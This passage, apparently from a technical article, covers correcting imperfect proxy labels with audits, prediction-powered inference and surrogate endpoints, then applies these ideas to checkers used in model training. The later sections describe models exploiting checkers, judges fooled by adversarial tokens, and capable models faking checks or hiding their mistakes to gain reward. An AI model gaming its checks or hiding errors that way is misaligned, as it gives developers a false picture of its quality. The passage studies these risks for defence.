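In the audit, the gap is −1 for 30 items, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 166, so its variance is about 0.153. The variance of the labels is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. With $n$ = 200 and $N$ = 10,000, the error bar is ±0.055. Almost all of it comes from the audit, so a million more outcome labels would narrow it only to ±0.054.

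The experts' 200 judgements alone would give 0.48 ± 0.069. Matching ±0.055 without the outcome labels would take about 316 judgements, so the 10,000 labels save 116 of them, a useful but modest reduction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample sizes within a budget. In this example, an error bar of ±0.03 needs about 730 judgements with the labels and 1,070 without them. At ten minutes per judgement, the labels save about 56 hours.

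Poor labels can make the estimate worse. If the checker and the experts disagreed on 30% of items instead of 17%, with the same average gap, the error bar would be ±0.074, wider than with the experts' judgements alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the labels by a weight $\lambda$ chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. The best weight in the running example is about 0.69, which narrows the error bar to ±0.051.

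All of this depends on the audit being random. Suppose a quarter of the solutions are long, the labels exceed the judgements on average by 0.37 on long solutions and 0.05 on short ones, and the experts skip the long ones to save time. The overall gap is still 0.13, but the experts would measure a gap of 0.05 and report 0.57 instead of 0.49. If all the errors on short solutions were false positives, the error bar would also shrink to about ±0.03, so the estimate would be wrong but look more precise, and the audited items would not reveal the problem.

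*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that an audit with few items of a given kind may be unable to correct errors on that kind, even if the method is valid in theory. It also warns that the labels must come from a procedure that did not learn from the data under study. If a developer replaces the outcome labels with scores from a detector trained on the audited items, the measured gap will probably be too small.

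### Audits that oversample some items

A developer who deliberately audits more high-scoring items needs to undo the imbalance afterwards. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. It gives every item a pseudo-label

$$\tilde Y=g+\frac{R}{\pi}(Y-g)$$

where $g$ is a prediction of the expert's judgement, $R$ is 1 for audited items and 0 for others, and $\pi$ is the item's chance of being audited. The prediction can come from a model trained on other audited items, or it can simply be the outcome label.

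Suppose the developer audits 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring items and 100 of the other 9,000, using the outcome label as $g$. Unaudited items keep their outcome labels. If the checker accepted an item but the expert rejected it, the pseudo-label is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 in the top tenth and 1 − 90 = −89 elsewhere. These values are extreme because each audited item represents 10 items in the top tenth and 90 in the rest.

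If the labels exceed the judgements by 0.30 in the top tenth and by 0.11 elsewhere, the weighted gap is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.129, and the corrected average is again 0.49. Averaging the 200 gaps without weights would give 0.205 and a corrected average of about 0.415, which is too low. Oversampling widens the error bar on the overall average from ±0.055 to about ±0.067, but it narrows the error bar on the gap in the top tenth from about ±0.20 to ±0.09.

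The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. It doesn't require accurate labels or any assumption about their errors, so it works under proxy mismatch as well as label noise. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate still biased a regression so much that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 sets of text, using a language model's labels and 100 expert labels. On a misinformation dataset, the model was 78% accurate, but the share estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9.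 The correction is therefore safe to use when the model's labels are bad, but it saves little work in that case.

Neither method repairs the label of an individual item, and both are much better suited to measuring a detector or a trained model than to retraining one. A developer could in principle train a detector on the pseudo-labels, because their average is right for every kind of item. But all the information they contain about the checker's errors comes from 200 judgements, and a single value of −89 can dominate a small group of items. Both methods also treat the experts as correct, so the corrected figure will be too high if persuasive wrong answers fool the experts.

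### When a proxy can replace the target

An audit describes only existing items, but a developer who plans to change a model and judge the change by outcome labels needs to know whether more favourable labels will mean better outputs. Medical researchers face the same question when they use a surrogate endpoint, an early or cheap measurement that replaces the outcome they care about, such as tumour size in place of survival.

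Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard. If a treatment has no effect on the true outcome, a valid test on the surrogate should also find no effect, and vice versa. Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Without the details about timing, and with $W$ for the treatment, the main one is

$$P(Y\mid Y',W)=P(Y\mid Y')$$

The treatment must make no further difference to the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not exactly cancel out in the average risk.

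The main condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours but also poison patients. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

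Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define because its requirements can conflict. To use advanced breast cancer in place of death when comparing screening programmes, researchers need a category broad enough that women outside it rarely die of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside it die at the same rate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a proxy failing. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trial, which enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The trial was stopped early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times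 as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5).

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the deaths occurred even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors intended, and that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality. The drugs probably caused deaths by slowing electrical conduction, which can set off dangerous rhythms in heart tissue that is short of blood. This effect does not act through the extra beats, so Prentice's condition fails.

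Karakasis and colleagues add that nearly four in five of the patients were within 30 days of their heart attack, and argue that doctors have wrongly applied the result to very different heart conditions. A surrogate's failure, like its success, is evidence about the particular treatments and patients studied.

### When a better proxy means a worse outcome

*Criteria for surrogate end points* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It shows that the paradox can happen even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria then in use.

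*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how it could happen on a website. A change greatly increases use among people who were unlikely to leave, and slightly reduces it among people who were likely to. Suppose weekly use alone determines who stays:

| Users | Hours before | Share who stay | Hours after | Share who stay |
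|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 regular users | 5 | 95% | 10 | 96% |
| 200 occasional users | 1 | 70% | 0.5 | 50% |

Average use nearly doubles, from 4.2 to 8.1 hours, but the number who stay falls from 900 to 868. Prentice's main condition holds exactly, because people with the same hours are equally likely to stay with or without the change. It makes the surrogate a valid test of whether the change has any effect, but doesn't guarantee that a higher average is an improvement.

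The main condition can also fail when an unmeasured factor causes both the surrogate and the outcome, even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. For example, loyal users may spend more hours on the site and also stay longer. If a gimmick adds hours without adding loyalty, users who spend ten hours on the site with the gimmick are less loyal than those who spend ten hours without it, so past data will overstate how many of the first group stay.

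### Combining short-term measures into an index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in the table by converting short-term measures into a predicted long-term outcome before averaging. They use one dataset to learn how short-term measures $S$ and background facts $X$ predict the long-term outcome. They then apply these predictions to a second dataset, from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures but not the long-term outcome. The difference in average predictions between treated and untreated people estimates the long-term effect. In the website example, predicting from each user's hours would correctly give 868.

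The method needs three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same $X$, treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation guarantees this, and letting people choose their treatment can break it.
- **Surrogacy:** among people in the experiment with the same $S$ and $X$, the outcome is unrelated to treatment. A path that bypasses $S$ breaks it, as in CAST, and so can an unmeasured common cause.
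- **Comparability:** people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. It fails if clicks in the old data came from informative advertisements and clicks in the new data come from clickbait.

The old data must also include people like those in the experiment (overlap). Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. For example, clickbait raises clicks but is less likely to raise the time people then spend on the seller's website, so using both measures should reduce the bias.

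Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for one location, learned the index from three others, and used only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data. The estimated effect on employment was close to the real one, with a standard error 35% smaller. The result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of programme in one state. Athey and colleagues also prove that the two datasets alone can't test the three conditions together, so they suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results.

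*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tried the approach on 200 experiments at Netflix. It concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more short experiments outweighs the lower reliability of each.

For a model trained on outcome labels, the treatment is the training itself. In the shortcut example, 475 of the 595 accepted solutions are sound, or 80%. If training makes the shortcut more common, an accepted solution becomes less likely to be sound, which breaks Prentice's condition. An audit before training can't detect this change, so the developer has to repeat the audit afterwards. If 80 of 100 accepted outputs are good before training and 60 of 100 are good after it, the share has dropped by 20 points, with an error bar of ±12 points. The developer also has to compare rejected outputs before and after training.

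### Fixing the checker or modelling its errors

If an audit shows that errors don't vary with any feature, correcting for the noise rates may be enough. When the records contain something closer to the target, changing the label is often the easiest repair, as it was for the hospital algorithm. Developers can also fix the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of Python tests, auditing 16 programs per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the false positives. In another study they cite, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Such repairs address mismatch at its source, but only for faults that somebody has looked for.

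Some errors have a known cause that the developer can't remove. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models the target and the proxy together. In its diabetes example, the proxy is a diagnosis, which uninsured people are less likely to get. In the model, each person has an unobserved severity. A person has diabetes if their severity is above zero, but is diagnosed only if it also exceeds a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance.

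Suppose people with certain characteristics have a 27% chance of diabetes. With a threshold of zero, they have the same chance of a diagnosis. If the threshold is one unit higher on the model's scale for those who are uninsured, their chance of a diagnosis falls to 12%. A detector trained on diagnoses would score them at 12%, whereas the joint model accounts for the threshold and recovers the 27% chance of diabetes.

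The threshold has to come from another source, because the same 12% could mean that uninsured people of this kind have less diabetes. Mikhaeil and colleagues take the missing facts from public health research on how common diabetes is. Their method also predicted behaviour better than dropping the neighbourhood feature did in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' model of crime and arrests, but it needed strong assumptions about how behaviour leads to arrest. Mikhaeil and colleagues present both cases as demonstrations and advise varying the unknown values to see how much the predictions change. If they change a lot, the developer needs an audit rather than a more elaborate model.

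### Combining checks whose errors differ

Suppose two checks each wrongly accept 20% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring an output to pass both means wrongly accepting only 4% of bad outputs but wrongly rejecting 19% of good ones. When one output in ten is good, the share of accepted outputs that are good rises from 33% to 69%. The second check adds nothing if it always makes the same errors as the first.

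Accepting an output that passes either check has the opposite effect, so it helps when answer comparisons are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that combines a rule with a language model in this way. It gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

Language models are poor checks on each other because their errors overlap so much. One method that adjusts for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study, combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent votes would achieve. Neither study used the combined verdict as a reward. Combining different types of checks is more promising. In one study, researchers used a detector of sound steps only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the detector supplied the whole reward.

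### Calling a trusted judge

A developer can also use a more reliable judge for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues rescued their arithmetic runs by using a perfect checker at every tenth step, or at every second step in the worst case. That took 12,800 trusted verdicts per run, or 64,000 in the worst case. At one minute each, a person would need about 210 or 1,070 hours to give them.

Human verdicts may do more to repair a proxy when they are targeted at particular cases, although measuring its errors still requires random selection. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

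Trusted verdicts can also improve the everyday judge. In another study, retraining a judge on the outputs that had fooled it cut its average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Training on a check or holding it back

A developer with a good check can use it as a training signal or save it to test the finished model. Training on it makes it a worse test, because models learn to pass whether or not they have the quality it stands for. But training may also produce more models that really have that quality. Both effects enter Bayes' rule:

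$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose the developer repeats the training run until a model passes. The figures here are invented:

| Use of the check | Good models per run | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Passing models that are good | Runs needed |
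|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3.8 |
| Trained on, large benefit | 60% | 95% | 60% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Trained on, small benefit | 40% | 95% | 60% | 51% | 1.4 |

If training on the check has a large benefit, it produces equally good models for a third of the cost. If the benefit is small, a developer who can afford several runs does better to hold the check back. A developer who can afford only one run and must use the result should train on the check in both cases, since 40% and 60% are both better than 20%.

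The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the runs as independent. Runs that use nearly the same method tend to share its faults, so each failure is also evidence that the method rarely produces good models. Using failures to compare methods is usually wiser than rerunning one method until a model passes. Repeatedly adjusting a method until its models pass also amounts to a slower form of training on the check.

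A check can be useful early in training and worthless at the end, because a capable model may be able to fake a check that a weaker one can't. In the worst case, bad models pass more often than good ones. For example, rewarding a model for reporting few mistakes could favour models that hide them.

Developers with several checks can train on some and hold back one whose errors have different causes. Human audits are the natural choice because they are too slow to supply most rewards and the developer can draw a fresh sample each time. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward.
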